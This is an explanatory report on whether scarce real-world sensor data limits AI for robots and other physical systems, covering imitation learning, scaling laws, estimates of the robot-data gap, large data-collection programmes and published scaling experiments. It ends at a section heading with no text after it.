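# Is real-world sensor data what limits AI for the physical world?

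## What do physical-world models learn from, and what would it mean for data to be the limit?

Physical-world models are AI models that predict or act in the physical world from sensor readings. Examples include the models that move a warehouse robot's arm, steer driverless cars and forecast the weather. Engineers train such a model rather than writing rules for it, adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs match a large set of recorded examples. Language models learn in much the same way from text, which was already available on the internet. Robots have no comparable stock of recordings, and *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) describes finding one as a key problem for the field. Many roboticists and investors go further and believe that the shortage of recorded real-world experience limits AI for the physical world more than computing power or learning methods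 do.

That claim is hard to test until it is clear what "holds back" means, and this depends on how the training works.

### Training on one recorded moment

Roboticists call a robot's learnt controller a policy, a model that maps what the robot senses to what it does next. The most direct way to train one is imitation learning, in which the policy learns to reproduce recorded demonstrations. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) presents the basic version, behaviour cloning, as an ordinary regression problem: predicting the demonstrator's action from the robot's situation.

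*Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation* (Allshire, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a complete working example using a pair of inexpensive robot arms. A person steers the arms by remote control through a task, such as loading plates into a dish rack, while a computer records the camera images and the movements. The movement recorded at each moment is the action label. One recorded attempt, with its sensor readings and any action labels, is a trajectory. The team collected 134,806 trajectories covering 195 tasks and 3,553 hours.

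Training takes a single moment out of a trajectory and goes through four steps:

1. Three camera images go into the policy, one from above and one from each gripper, each 224 by 224 pixels. With them go 14 numbers for the current positions of the joints and a written instruction naming the task.
2. The policy outputs a predicted movement: target positions for the joints at each of the next 30 steps. The robot runs at 30 steps a second, so this is one second of motion.
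3. The training program compares the prediction with the movement the person actually steered the arms through in that second. The recorded movement is the right answer.
4. The program works out how much each parameter contributed to the error and shifts each one slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller.

In its simplest form, as in *HyperVLA* (2025), the error is (â − a)², where a is the recorded action and â the predicted one. Allshire and colleagues use a variant called diffusion. The policy is given a copy of the recorded movement with random noise mixed in and learns to recover the original, so the target is still the recorded movement. One of their training runs adjusts the policy 200,000 times, using 4,608 examples each time, or about 920 million in all. If the recordings hold 30 moments a second, 3,553 hours contain roughly 384 million moments, so the run uses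 each one more than twice on average.

A policy trained like this runs into trouble that its training error does not show, because it learned from situations a competent person produced but must act in situations that result from its own actions. A small mistake puts the gripper somewhere no demonstration went, which makes the next prediction worse, and the errors accumulate. *Physical AI* (Shanghai AI Laboratory's Physical Intelligence Team, 2026) gives the theoretical worst case. If the policy errs with probability ε at each step in the demonstrator's situations, the extra error over a task of T steps can grow as T²ε, so a task ten times as long can have a hundred times as much extra error. The usual remedy is to collect more recordings, of people correcting the robot after it makes mistakes.

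Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrator. The robot makes attempts, a program scores them, and training makes the successful actions more likely. This is slow and expensive on real robots. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, adds that trial and error can break things, and that many real scenes cannot be reset exactly for another try.

### Kinds of recording, kinds of model

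Five kinds of recording supply most of the examples, and they differ in how much they capture of what a robot needs.

- Teleoperation is the method just described, a person steering a robot by remote control while its sensors and motors are recorded. The movements are ones the robot can really make, but every hour ties up a robot and an operator, and Potter's understanding is that only a fraction of the material ends up being useful.
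- Handheld-gripper data, often called UMI data, come from people doing tasks with an instrumented gripper held or worn on the hand, with no robot present. They capture the gripper's path through real kitchens and workshops. They lack the positions of the robot's arm joints, and usually forces as well.
- Egocentric video is filmed from the wearer's own viewpoint, often with hand tracking. It is cheap and varied, but a hand is not a gripper, and the video contains no robot commands.
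- In simulation, a physics program computes what a virtual robot's movements would lead to. Every label is exact and every reset is free. The consequences are only as accurate as the program's treatment of friction, contact and materials.
- Logs from working machines are what cars or robots store during ordinary use. They hold real actions with real outcomes, failures included, though a machine that keeps doing the same job mostly logs the same thing.

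The models differ in which of these recordings they can use. A vision-language-action model begins as a model trained on images and text, and engineers then train it to output robot movements. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) traces the design to Google's RT-2 of 2023. RT-2 took a camera image and a written request and produced a short string of numbers that set the gripper's position, angle and opening, then repeated the process with a fresh image. Its robot data came from 13 robots that people teleoperated through more than 130,000 tasks over 17 months. When asked to move a Coke can to Taylor Swift, the robot grabbed the can and moved it towards a photograph of the singer. RT-2 had learned who she was from web data, since she appeared nowhere in the robot recordings.

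A world model predicts what will happen next, often as video, given the present state and an action. To control a robot, it needs a further planning or control mechanism to turn its predictions into a choice of action (Zhang, Zeng and Zhang, 2026, *From World Models to World Action Models*). A world-action model predicts both the future video and the robot's actions.

An imitation policy needs action labels because it is trained to reproduce those actions. A world model that predicts the consequences of particular actions needs them too. Plain video prediction does not, because its training target is the next frame, and ordinary video is far more plentiful than labelled robot trajectories. *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026) explains that a single world-action model can learn from both unlabelled video and robot trajectories. *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation* (2026) describes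 an early example, GR-1, which first learned to predict frames of egocentric video and then learned to predict robot actions together with future images. "Data" therefore covers several kinds of recordings, and labelled robot trajectories can be scarce even when video is abundant.

### The scaling formula

Researchers describe how a model's error falls as its inputs grow with fitted curves called scaling laws. The standard ones come from language models. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that error falls smoothly with model size, data or computing power, provided the other two are not the bottleneck. With either size or data fixed, raising the other brought diminishing returns. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted the form that most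 later work starts from:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

- L is the model's error, the gap between its predictions and the recorded answers.
- N is the size of the model, counted in parameters.
- D is the amount of training data. For language it is a count of tokens, which are words or pieces of words; for robots it might be hours or trajectories.
- E is the floor, the error that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data.
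- A, B, a and b are positive constants that researchers fit to experiments. The exponents a and b set how fast error falls as N and D grow.

A/N^a is the part of the error due to the model being too small, and B/D^b is the part due to training on too little data. For text, E is the error that remains because language itself is unpredictable. For a robot, E would also include error from whatever the sensors fail to register, such as grip force in a recording made without touch sensors.

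A second rule, C = 6ND, estimates the computing power used in training, where C is the number of arithmetic operations. Kaplan and colleagues count about two operations per parameter to make each prediction and about four more to work out the corrections. If D is the size of the dataset, the rule assumes a single pass over the data, as *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) specifies. A run that repeats the data, like the one Allshire and colleagues describe, uses proportionally more operations.

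### When data binds

The binding constraint is the input whose increase would improve results most for the same money or time. The formula can help identify it, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose both exponents are 0.3, the data term is 0.20 and the model-size term is 0.05. Doubling the data divides the data term by 2^0.3, or about 1.23, which cuts the error by about 0.038. Doubling the model size cuts it by about 0.009. Even an infinitely large model would cut the error by only 0.05, which is less than doubling the data twice would.

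Doubling either the data or the model doubles the compute, so on computing cost alone, doubling the data is clearly the better choice. But someone also has to collect the data, and if doubling it cost more than four times as much as doubling the model, the advantage would disappear. This is a real possibility in robotics, where C leaves out the robots, the operators and the hours spent putting objects back. *Physical AI* therefore proposes ranking possible next steps, such as a new site, a batch of simulations or a calibration test, by expected gain in real performance per unit of cost. The advantage of more data also shrinks as the dataset grows. In the example, the two terms would be equal after a roughly hundredfold increase in data, and model size would then matter as much as data.

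Whether data is scarce is a separate question from whether it binds. Data is scarce when there is little of it by some measure, and robot data is scarce by most measures. The roboticist Ken Goldberg puts the gap between robot data and the text and images used to train vision-language models at about 100,000 years. Data binds when adding more of it would help more than any other use of the same resources. It can bind without being scarce, as it did for language models in 2022. Text was abundant, but laboratories kept enlarging their models while still training them on about 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues used the same amount of computation as Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, to train Chinchilla, a model a quarter of the size, on more than four times as much text. Chinchilla performed better across a wide range of tests.

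Data can also be scarce without being the limit. A robot that has to fit a key into a lock may have very few recordings to learn from, but if its gripper hides the keyhole from the camera, a thousand more would not show it, while a second camera would. *Physical AI* cites a simulation study of high-precision tasks in which adding a wrist camera let the system reach higher precision, and warns that when a policy stops improving, the cause may be missing sensor input, an inadequate model or the wrong training objective.

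*Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) partly reconstructed the data behind the 2022 fit of the formula and found that the published constants did not describe those data well, so the exact exponents are uncertain even for text. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) found a fault in the formula's structure, which adds separate terms for model size and data as though their effects were independent. In their language-model experiments, increasing both together lowered error more than the sum of the separate gains, and the standard formula was off by several percent where size and data were most out of balance. A robot policy with billions of parameters and a few thousand hours of recordings may well be similarly out of balance. If size and data interact the same way there, part of the benefit of a bigger model will come only with more data.

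Robot recordings also fit poorly with three assumptions that *Physical AI* identifies in the usual use of scaling laws: that every unit of data is equally useful for training, that computing power is the only expense, and that a model with lower error is a better model. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, and ten hours recorded in one kitchen are less useful than one hour in each of ten kitchens. Whether lower error means a better model depends on how error is measured. When Allshire and colleagues compared their models' scores with success on real tasks, the distance between predicted and recorded movements on held-out recordings tracked success well. The usual validation loss, which is the training objective computed on held-out recordings, showed no significant relation to success. Where results from real trials are available, success in those trials is the safer measure.

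If data is what binds, four things should follow.

1. More data should clearly improve results with the model and the training method held fixed. A flat curve would count against the claim, unless the added recordings merely repeated the old ones.

2. A larger model or more computing power should help little with the data held fixed. This is harder to check than it sounds. RT-2 had billions of parameters against 35 million for its predecessor, RT-1, and coped far better with new objects and scenes, but the larger model also brought a web's worth of images and text with it. Its success counts against a limit set by robot data alone. It does not separate size from data in general. Compute spent on simulation muddies the comparison in the same way, because it produces more data.

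3. A new learning method should help mainly by needing less data. Its advantage should then look like a multiplied D, large when recordings are few and shrinking as they accumulate. A method that keeps its lead however much data there is has lowered the floor E, or removed some obstacle that more recordings would have left in place.

4. Fields with plentiful sensor data should be largely solved. Car fleets and weather services have been recording for years at a scale no robot laboratory approaches. If their models still fall short, something besides the quantity of data is limiting them, although "solved" is a much stricter standard for a car in traffic than for a forecast of tomorrow's rain.

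## How large is the gap between robot data and text data, and how fast is it closing?

How scarce robot data looks depends heavily on the unit. Ken Goldberg, of the University of California, Berkeley, measures in human time and puts the gap between robots and language models at 100,000 years. Yann LeCun, who ran AI research at Meta for 12 years, counts in bytes and argues that a four-year-old has taken in about as much data through sight as there is in all the text on the internet. Companies that collect robot data count in hours. By October 2026 one of them was receiving 13 years of video every day, though very little of the new material records a robot moving.

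### Goldberg's 100,000 years

Goldberg (2025), in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics*, an editorial for the journal *Science Robotics*, estimates how long a person would need to read or view the text and images that go into training a large vision-language model. The answer is on the order of 100,000 years. Goldberg does not print the arithmetic, and credits a post by Kevin Black of the robotics company Physical Intelligence. LeCun has published a very similar sum for text alone, and Le (2025), in *Model Distillation*, copies out the conversion rates:

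1. A large language model trains on about 10^13 (ten trillion) tokens.
2. A token is about 0.75 of a word, which makes 7.5 trillion words.
3. A person reads 250 words a minute, so the text takes 30 billion minutes, or 500 million hours.
4. At eight hours a day, that is about 170,000 years.

Someone reading round the clock, rather than eight hours a day, would finish the same text in 57,000 years. Robot recordings are measured in hours, and the simplest way to convert those to years is to divide by 8,766, the number of hours in a year. Comparing reading years of eight-hour days with recording years of 24-hour days therefore makes the gap look three times as large as it is. At 24 hours a day, 100,000 years is about 877 million hours, or 17.5 trillion tokens at the rates above. That is a reasonable round number for a large model, accurate to within a factor of two or three. The 100,000-year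 figure has to be read loosely anyway, because the editorial applies it to text and images together, while Goldberg applies it to text alone in an interview, The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren't advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025).

For robots, Goldberg counts only recordings that pair video with the robot's motion commands. Most come from teleoperation, where eight hours of work yields at most eight hours of data. The largest such dataset reported by August 2025 held about one year of data. Many robots and operators working in parallel had gathered it in less than a year. If the field adds one year of data per year, it will take 100,000 years to match a chatbot's training set.

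Goldberg means this as a provocation, not a forecast, and the rest of the editorial is about how to collect data faster. The extrapolation assumes that collection continues at its 2025 pace, but Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, is a counterexample. Its parcel-sorting machines logged 22 years of data over four years while sorting more than 100 million packages, which is more than five years of data per calendar year. Goldberg leaves this data out of the one-year figure, presumably because sorting parcels is one narrow job.

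The extrapolation also assumes that a capable robot needs as much data as a current chatbot. Before Chinchilla, language models were usually trained on 300 billion tokens, and they already wrote fluent text. Reading that much at the same speed would take 15 million hours, or about 1,700 years. If a robot needed only that much data, the gap would be nearly 60 times smaller.

Goldberg thinks the true requirement is larger than 100,000 years. At ICRA 2026, the field's main conference, he argued that language is a one-dimensional string of tokens and an image has two dimensions, whereas a humanoid with two dexterous hands soon has more than 50 joints to control, according to Leiphone's edited Chinese transcript, *UC Berkeley Ken Goldberg 教授：具身数据规模落后十万年，你仍然相信数据万能吗？*. This comparison is suggestive but limited evidence. Useful movements fill only a small part of the space of possible joint movements,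 since the joints of a hand closing on a mug move together. And a policy built on a model trained on the web's text and images, as RT-2 was, doesn't have to learn everything from robot data.

In the same talk, Goldberg put the stock of robot data at "a few years", up from one, and left the gap at 100,000 years. The difference is still about 100,000 years, but the scaling formula depends on the ratio, because each doubling of the data cuts the data term by the same fraction, whether from one year to two or from 1,000 to 2,000. Measured in doublings, the increase from one year to three covers nearly a tenth of the distance to 100,000.

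The editorial appeared alongside *Data will solve robotics and automation* (Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2025), which records a debate among leading roboticists at ICRA 2025 in Atlanta, moderated by Goldberg. According to MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics*, Daniela Rus and Russ Tedrake, both of MIT, spoke in favor of data. Rus argued that physical equations work in controlled settings but fail outside them, and that no first-principles model captures a job like folding laundry. Tedrake described a two-armed robot that learned to core and slice apples. As the team added demonstrations across several tasks, the robot began to recover from slips that engineers once had to handle with hand-written code.

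Leslie Kaelbling, Aude Billard and Frank Park argued for mathematical models. Billard's objection bears most directly on the gap. She argued that real-world data is scarce, simulation is limited and tasks vary endlessly, so robotics cannot count on repeating the success of language models. Kaelbling worried about systems that work and then suddenly fail. Park argued that known principles of motion and force can guide what data to collect, and Animesh Garg wanted to combine models with data. Little of this contradicts Goldberg's measurement. The two sides disagree about how much of the gap robots need to close, since robots don't have to learn from recordings any physics that engineers build in. Tedrake, who argued for data, also expected to need both data and models, and said that solving robotics "may take decades".

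### LeCun's count in bytes

The current version of LeCun's comparison estimates that a four-year-old has seen about 50 times as much data as a language model's training text contains, a more modest gap than the comparison is often quoted as showing. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun* (2024), LeCun put the training text at 10^13 tokens of two bytes each, or 2 × 10^13 bytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about 20 megabytes a second, which LeCun elsewhere derives from a million fibres per eye at ten bytes a second each. Multiplying the waking time by that rate gives about 10^15 bytes.

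By 2026, LeCun's estimates of the text data and the child's visual data were about equal. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* reports that he told a Paris conference that all the text on the internet comes to about 10^14 bytes, or 400,000 years of reading, and that a four-year-old has taken in about the same amount by eye. If the child's waking hours are still 16,000, the implied rate is about 1.7 megabytes a second, less than a tenth of the earlier one. The text estimate grew fivefold, partly because it counts more bytes per token. The earlier estimate used two bytes, roughly the space needed to store a token's code number. At the earlier reading pace, 10^14 bytes over 400,000 years works out to a little over four bytes a token, which is closer to the length of the written characters.

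So the fiftyfold lead came largely from one uncertain number. Some estimates of the optic nerve's capacity are even lower, at one to ten megabits a second, and would mean that the child has taken in less data than the internet's text contains. Lex Fridman, who was interviewing LeCun, objected that language is already heavily compressed, so a byte of text may carry far more knowledge than a byte of vision. LeCun argues that video's redundancy makes it good to learn from, because a model can only learn to predict what is partly predictable.

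The size of the gap depends on whether data is measured in bytes or in time. Allshire's team recorded 3,553 hours of robot data. At one byte per colour value and 30 moments a second, the three camera images alone take up 13.5 million bytes a second, or 1.7 × 10^14 bytes in all. That is more than LeCun's figure for all the text on the internet. Goldberg measures data by time, and by that measure the same dataset is five months long, about 250,000 times too small.

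Most of those bytes repeat the previous frame, often showing a stationary table. The action labels, stored at four bytes per number, take up about 21 gigabytes, or roughly one byte for every 8,000 bytes of pixels.

Counting data in hours avoids the inflated totals that come from counting pixels, but it ignores variety. Goldberg, who co-wrote the Open X-Embodiment paper, questioned at ICRA how much variety there is in that dataset, which pools data from many laboratories. It covers about 160,000 tasks, but the most common words in their descriptions are "pick", "move" and "push", and Goldberg thinks most of the tasks amount to picking up one object and putting it on another.

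A count of hours also combines teleoperation with egocentric video, which lacks action labels. By that count, a child's 16,000 waking hours come to only 1.8 years, less than the "few years" Goldberg credited to robots in 2026. This makes it hard to treat 100,000 years of data as a requirement of the physical world. It does not show that two years of recordings should be enough for a robot, because children have touch, choose their own actions and inherit a brain shaped by evolution.

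### The supply in hours

A year has 8,766 hours, so 270,000 hours is about 31 years, a million hours is about 114 years, and Goldberg's 100,000 years is about 877 million hours.

Cheaper equipment started the recent growth in robot data. In *Maybe Data Really is All You Need*, the roboticist Chris Paxton credits ALOHA, a set of low-cost arms for teleoperation, and UMI, a handheld gripper. A mobile ALOHA kit with four arms costs a little over $30,000, about what one research arm cost when Paxton was a graduate student. Larger operations followed, and the data supplier Scale AI collected more than 100,000 hours of real-world robotics data in 2025, according to IBM's *The data gap that's holding back robotics*. Paxton expects data to solve robotics eventually, but thinks human collection will run into limits and robots will then have to gather their own.

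The totals rose much faster once companies began paying the public to film themselves. Figure, an American maker of humanoid robots, opened its Index platform on 25 August 2026 (Synced, *宇树风波后，具身智能还值得相信吗？*, 2026). Anyone can use the app to record household or workplace tasks and earn money for the footage. Figure's *Introducing Index* reports that in four months of unannounced operation people had uploaded more than 16 million videos, that 30 minutes of footage was arriving every second, and that the company had paid out $15 million. Figure planned to spend over $1 billion on data and compute in the following 12 months. It had first tried buying data, but found that vendors could not meet its needs for volume, variety or quality.

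These are the company's own numbers, but they are consistent with one another. Thirty minutes a second is 43,200 hours a day, or 4.9 years, as Figure states. That is about an hour a day for each of the 44,000 people who used the app each week.

Two months later the rate had nearly tripled. Eastmoney's *Figure大会透露未来路线* (2026), reporting on a staff meeting that Figure put online on 22 October, gives 37.5 million videos and an upload rate of 81 minutes of footage per second, which is about 116,600 hours, or 13.3 years, a day. If the rate stayed between its August and October levels during the eight weeks between the two announcements, people uploaded 2.4 to 6.5 million hours of footage, or roughly 280 to 750 years.

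The training set is smaller than the total footage uploaded. Figure screens uploads for quality, has analysts look for cheating, discards segments that closely resemble footage it already has, and rebalances the rest across tasks. It does not say how much footage remains. It then adds text captions, which describe what a person is doing but not how a robot should move its joints.

Memories.ai, a San Francisco start-up founded by two former Meta researchers, takes the same approach with a camera worn on the head, chest or wrist. The company says contributors recorded more than a million hours in its platform's first month of testing, and it aims for more than ten million by March 2027 (Shao, 2026, *In the Race for Robot Training Data*). Rick Zhuang of Nvidia told Shao that recognising an activity in a video is different from working out exactly how a hand grips a tool, particularly when the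 camera moves and objects hide one another. Labels for such moments still need human review. Zhuang considers human video most useful alongside robot demonstrations and simulation, and his caution is somewhat more credible because Nvidia is a business partner of Memories.ai.

Chinese companies are collecting on a similar scale. Peng (2026), in *机器人数据喷涌，但危险的信号也出现了*, an article for the financial news outlet Yicai, reports that Maniformer (觅蜂) has gathered a million hours of data, all without robots. Nearly 500,000 hours come from people working bare-handed with a head-worn device, 350,000 from wrist cameras and nearly 150,000 from handheld grippers, whose recordings transfer to robots most directly. The retailer JD.com has started a collection programme in Suqian, also with head-worn devices, and aims for more than ten million hours within two years.

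Maniformer's chairman, Yao Maoqing, told Yicai that the data bottleneck has eased, though Yao expects physical AI to need at least tens of millions of hours. But Xiaogang Wang, chairman of the Chinese firm ACE Robotics, says the industry has gathered only about 100,000 hours over the past few years, according to Synced. Scale AI alone passed that total in 2025, and Ambi has nearly twice as much from its sorting machines, so Wang must be using a narrower definition. Both chairmen have a commercial interest in their claims. Yao's company supplies data, and a shortage helps justify ACE's plan to collect tens of millions of hours from sensors worn by factory workers.

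| Collection | What it records | Hours | Years | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest teleoperation dataset reported by August 2025 | Robot video with motion commands | about 9,000 | 1 | Goldberg |
| Scale AI, during 2025 | Real-world robotics data | over 100,000 | over 11 | IBM |
| Ambi Robotics, over four years | Logs from parcel-sorting robots | about 193,000 | 22 | Goldberg |
| Maniformer, by September 2026 | People with head cameras, wrist cameras or grippers | 1 million | 114 | Peng |
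| Memories.ai, first month | Egocentric video | over 1 million | over 114 | Shao |
| Figure's Index, one day in October 2026 | Video of people doing tasks, before filtering | 116,600 | 13 | Eastmoney |
| JD.com, two-year target | People with head-worn devices | over 10 million | over 1,141 | Peng |
| YouTube | Video of every kind | about 307 million | 35,000 | Goldberg |
| A vision-language model's text and images | Reading and viewing time | about 877 million | 100,000 | Goldberg |

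The gap is therefore closing much faster for video of people than for recordings of robots with their motion commands, the only kind of data Goldberg counts. Those robot recordings grew from about one year's worth to a few years' worth between August 2025 and mid-2026, which is still short of Goldberg's total of 877 million hours by a factor in the tens of thousands. Video of people is much closer. Eight weeks of uploads to Index alone come to between 1/360 and 1/130 of that total, and at October's rate the platform would reach it in about 21 years, even without any of the hundredfold growth that Figure says it is working towards. Whether video of people can substitute for robot recordings matters more than the amount of either.

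Brett Adcock, Figure's chief executive, told staff that the company spends $8.1 million a week on data, according to Eastmoney. At October's rate of uploads, that is about $10 per hour of raw footage. A text-sized stock of video of people, 877 million hours, would cost about $8.7 billion at that price. Venture investors put nearly $12 billion into humanoid start-ups in 2026 up to the end of November (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Investors have put nearly $12 billion into humanoid robots this year*), so a single year's funding could in principle pay for it. Lichtenberg also quotes Oana Jinga, a co-founder of Dexory, a warehouse-robot company that sells the data its robots collect, as saying that the industry does not have enough data to train physical AI properly.

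Teleoperation, which requires a robot as well as a person, does not get cheaper in this way. The Shougang Park data centre in Beijing, the city's first large data facility for humanoid robots, opened in March 2025 with a hundred robots in ten mock settings, including car assembly and retail. One of its goals was to trade more than a million data records a year. Peng reports that by September 2026 the centre had stopped operating and its partner, the robot maker RealMan, had withdrawn. The operator told Chinese media that it is refitting the site and will turn to world models and 3D scene reconstruction.

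Peng also quotes a manager at an unnamed technology company on why such centres struggle. They must pay for electricity, staff and floor space, and a tidy mock kitchen lacks the changing light and passers-by of a real one. The manager says eight hours of an employee's work often yields only one usable hour of data. At that rate, a hundred robots each running one shift a day would produce 36,500 usable hours a year. Index takes in that many hours of raw video in less than eight hours.

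## What happens when robots are given more real-world data?

Robots get better with more real-world data. In nearly every large experiment published since late 2025, training the same model on more recordings lowered its prediction error, and where engineers also tested it on real robots, success usually rose too. It is less clear how quickly the gains shrink as data is added, or whether a larger model would have helped just as much. Many of the clearest curves plot prediction error on stored recordings, which is a less reliable guide to success on real robots than it seems.

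### GEN-0

The robotics start-up Generalist AI reported the largest of these experiments in November 2025. Its *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* describes a family of policies trained on 270,000 hours of recordings of objects being handled in thousands of homes, warehouses and workplaces. The recordings came from both robots and other devices, but the company does not say how much came from each.

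Its engineers trained copies of the model on subsets of different sizes, a stage called pretraining. They then trained each copy on 16 sets of tasks, such as building Lego and packing fast food. This narrower second stage is post-training. Copies that had seen more pretraining data predicted the next movement more accurately on all 16 sets. For a given task set, the results followed a simple curve:

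L(D) = (D_c/D)^α

Here D is the number of pretraining trajectories, L is the prediction error after post-training, and D_c and α are fitted constants. The company uses such curves to estimate how much data a customer's task will need, and has extended the curve for handling clothes to a billion trajectories.

It also compared the models on real robots, using evaluators who did not know which model they were watching. With 5.6 hours of task-specific data, models with more pretraining succeeded more often. The highest success rates, up to 99% in some cases, came from combining the full pretraining set with more than 550 hours of task-specific data. So even with 270,000 hours of pretraining data, increasing the task-specific data about a hundredfold still helped. Different people recorded the two datasets in different places, which makes it unlikely that the pretraining data contained the test.

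Model size also mattered. On a long task that the engineers had kept out of training, models with one billion parameters stopped improving early, while those with six and seven billion kept improving. Generalist AI calls this early stop "ossification", a term from language-model research, and describes the change between sizes as a "phase transition". Three sizes, two of them nearly the same, are thin evidence for a sharp threshold, but they do show that a model can be too small for its data.

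Another experiment compared eight pretraining datasets from three suppliers. The company concludes that quality and diversity matter more than volume, but errors on dexterous tasks differ by less than 5% between the best and worst datasets. Merging two of one supplier's datasets gave a higher error than using either alone, yet the merged set came first or second on another measure, which checks whether the movements a model generates stay close to ones people made. The comparison omits the size of each dataset, so it shows that the choice of data matters, but not that it matters more than the amount.

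Generalist AI's own curves seem to show that data still limits robotics, although the company announced that the field is "no longer limited by data". With the model and method held fixed, error was still falling at the largest dataset, as one would expect if data were the limit.

The contradiction mostly disappears if we separate whether data is scarce from whether more of it would improve a model. The company was talking about supply. It had far more recordings than other robotics groups had reported, it was adding another 10,000 hours each week, and its smallest models could no longer make use of them. A billion-parameter model was now limited by its size, but more data would still have helped a seven-billion-parameter model, even though data was no longer hard to get.

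The company's training system can process 6.85 years of recordings a day. At that speed, one pass through all 270,000 hours takes four and a half days, and a week's new recordings take about four hours. Data collection therefore seems to have limited progress more than computing did, at least for models of this size. At 10,000 hours a week, the dataset would take 27 weeks to double and another 54 to double again.

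### How much more data halves the error?

How much those doublings are worth depends on α, which Generalist AI does not state. To halve L, D^α has to double, so the data must grow by a factor of 2^(1/α). Kaplan and colleagues fitted the same formula to text and published an exponent of about 0.095. If that held for GEN-0:

1. 1/α would be about 10.5.
2. The data would have to grow by 2^10.5, or nearly 1,500 times.
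3. Starting from 270,000 hours, that is about 400 million hours. At 10,000 hours a week, collecting them would take more than 750 years.

Hoffmann and colleagues found an exponent for data of about 0.28, also for text. That exponent implies 12 times as much data, or roughly 3.2 million hours, which the company could collect in less than six years.

The two answers differ so much largely because the calculation with Hoffmann's formula sets aside the floor E and halves only the data term, while the one with Kaplan's halves the whole error. Generalist AI's formula, like Kaplan's, has no floor, so taken literally it implies that enough data would bring the error to zero. This can't be right, because two people will move a shirt to a hanger along different paths, and no model can predict exactly which path a person will take. The formula may fit well over the range the company tested and still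 predict too little error at a billion trajectories.

Exponents for text may not apply to robots. Xiaomi has published results that can be used to calculate a rough exponent for robot failures.

### More data or a bigger model?

*Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), by the robotics team at the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, describes a vision-language-action model pretrained on more than 100,000 hours of handheld-gripper data. The team then adapted the model to robot bodies using about 10,000 more hours of data, including over 7,200 from Xiaomi's own robots. The scaling experiments used only about 20,000 of the pretraining hours because the team lacked the computing budget for more.

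The engineers varied the pretraining data and the model size separately. They then tested the robots on storing shoes, packing bags, organising tables and tidying sofas, in rooms and with objects the robots had never seen.

| Pretraining data | Model size (parameters) | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.1 billion | 26% | 74% |
| 2,500 hours | 5.1 billion | 53% | 47% |
| 10,000 hours | 5.1 billion | 69% | 31% |
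| 20,000 hours | 5.1 billion | 75% | 25% |
| 20,000 hours | 2.6 billion | 61% | 39% |
| 20,000 hours | 10.5 billion | 79% | 21% |

The last doubling of the data, from 10,000 to 20,000 hours, added only six percentage points to the success rate, and the team notes that gains were moderating. But the failure rate fell by about 19% in that doubling, the same as for each doubling between 2,500 and 10,000 hours. This corresponds to a power law with an exponent of about 0.3, so halving the failures would take roughly ten times as much data.

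Collecting that much more data may be feasible for halving the failure rate once, but high reliability requires several halvings. If the trend continued, 95% success would take about four million hours of data and 99% about 800 million, which is close to Goldberg's estimate for text. This extrapolation deserves little weight because it rests on three points, and the number of trials may have been small. The shoe task's scores of 58, 75 and 92% for the three model sizes would match 7, 9 and 11 successes in 12 attempts.

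Xiaomi's team calls data volume the primary bottleneck because prediction error differed more between dataset sizes than between model sizes. On the robots, however, model size and data volume had nearly equal effects. Doubling the model from 5.1 to 10.5 billion parameters cut failures by 16%, and the last doubling of the data cut them by 19%. The earlier increase from 2.6 to 5.1 billion parameters cut failures by 36%. As with RT-2, some of the gain may come from what the larger models had already learned from the web. Even so, if data alone were the limit, a bigger model should have helped much less.

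Teleoperated data shows the same upward trend. *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes LingBot-VLA, which the robotics company Robbyant trained on about 20,000 hours of data from nine kinds of two-armed robot. On 25 tasks, success rose steadily as pretraining data increased from 3,000 to 20,000 hours, with no sign of levelling off. The trend was similar on each of three robot platforms.

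The success rate was still low, however. Across the full benchmark of 100 tasks on four platforms, with 130 demonstrations of each task for post-training, the best version of LingBot-VLA succeeded 17% of the time. The strongest of three competing models managed 13%. LingBot-VLA scored 89% on a simulated benchmark, so success rates from different groups reflect the difficulty of the tasks as much as the quality of the models. At 17%, there is plenty of room for more data to help, but the upward trend gives no reason to expect the same kind of data to raise a robot's success rate to 99%.

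### What repeated recordings are worth

When recordings are scarce, engineers usually train on them several times. *Mind to Hand* (2025), by the robot maker Astribot, tests a scaling law that discounts this repetition, which language-model researchers had developed for the same problem. It replaces the amount of data D with an effective amount D′:

D′ = U + U·R*·(1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the amount of unique data, R is the number of times training repeats it, and R* is a fitted constant that sets how quickly repeats lose their value. If R* is 10, ten repeats add as much as about 6.3 new datasets of the same size, and unlimited repeats add as much as ten. Counting the first pass, a thousand hours of data can therefore count as at most 11,000 hours of unique data. A company that reaches this limit has to collect new data, because more computing power won't raise it.

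Astribot's team tested the law on pick-and-place recordings, keeping the model fixed, and the law's predictions closely matched the measured error. The team did not test whether the law predicts success on a robot. It also found that a model trained without artificial changes to lighting and viewpoint did poorly on images with those changes, so the figure for unique data depends on what counts as new.

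When Xiaomi's engineers trained on 2,500 or 5,000 hours, error on held-out recordings fell at first and then rose, because the model was fitting the peculiarities of the few recordings it had. The formula doesn't account for this rise. In it, repeating the same data can stop helping but never makes the model worse. A model trained on a small robot dataset can therefore perform worse than the formula predicts.

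### General experience in place of task data

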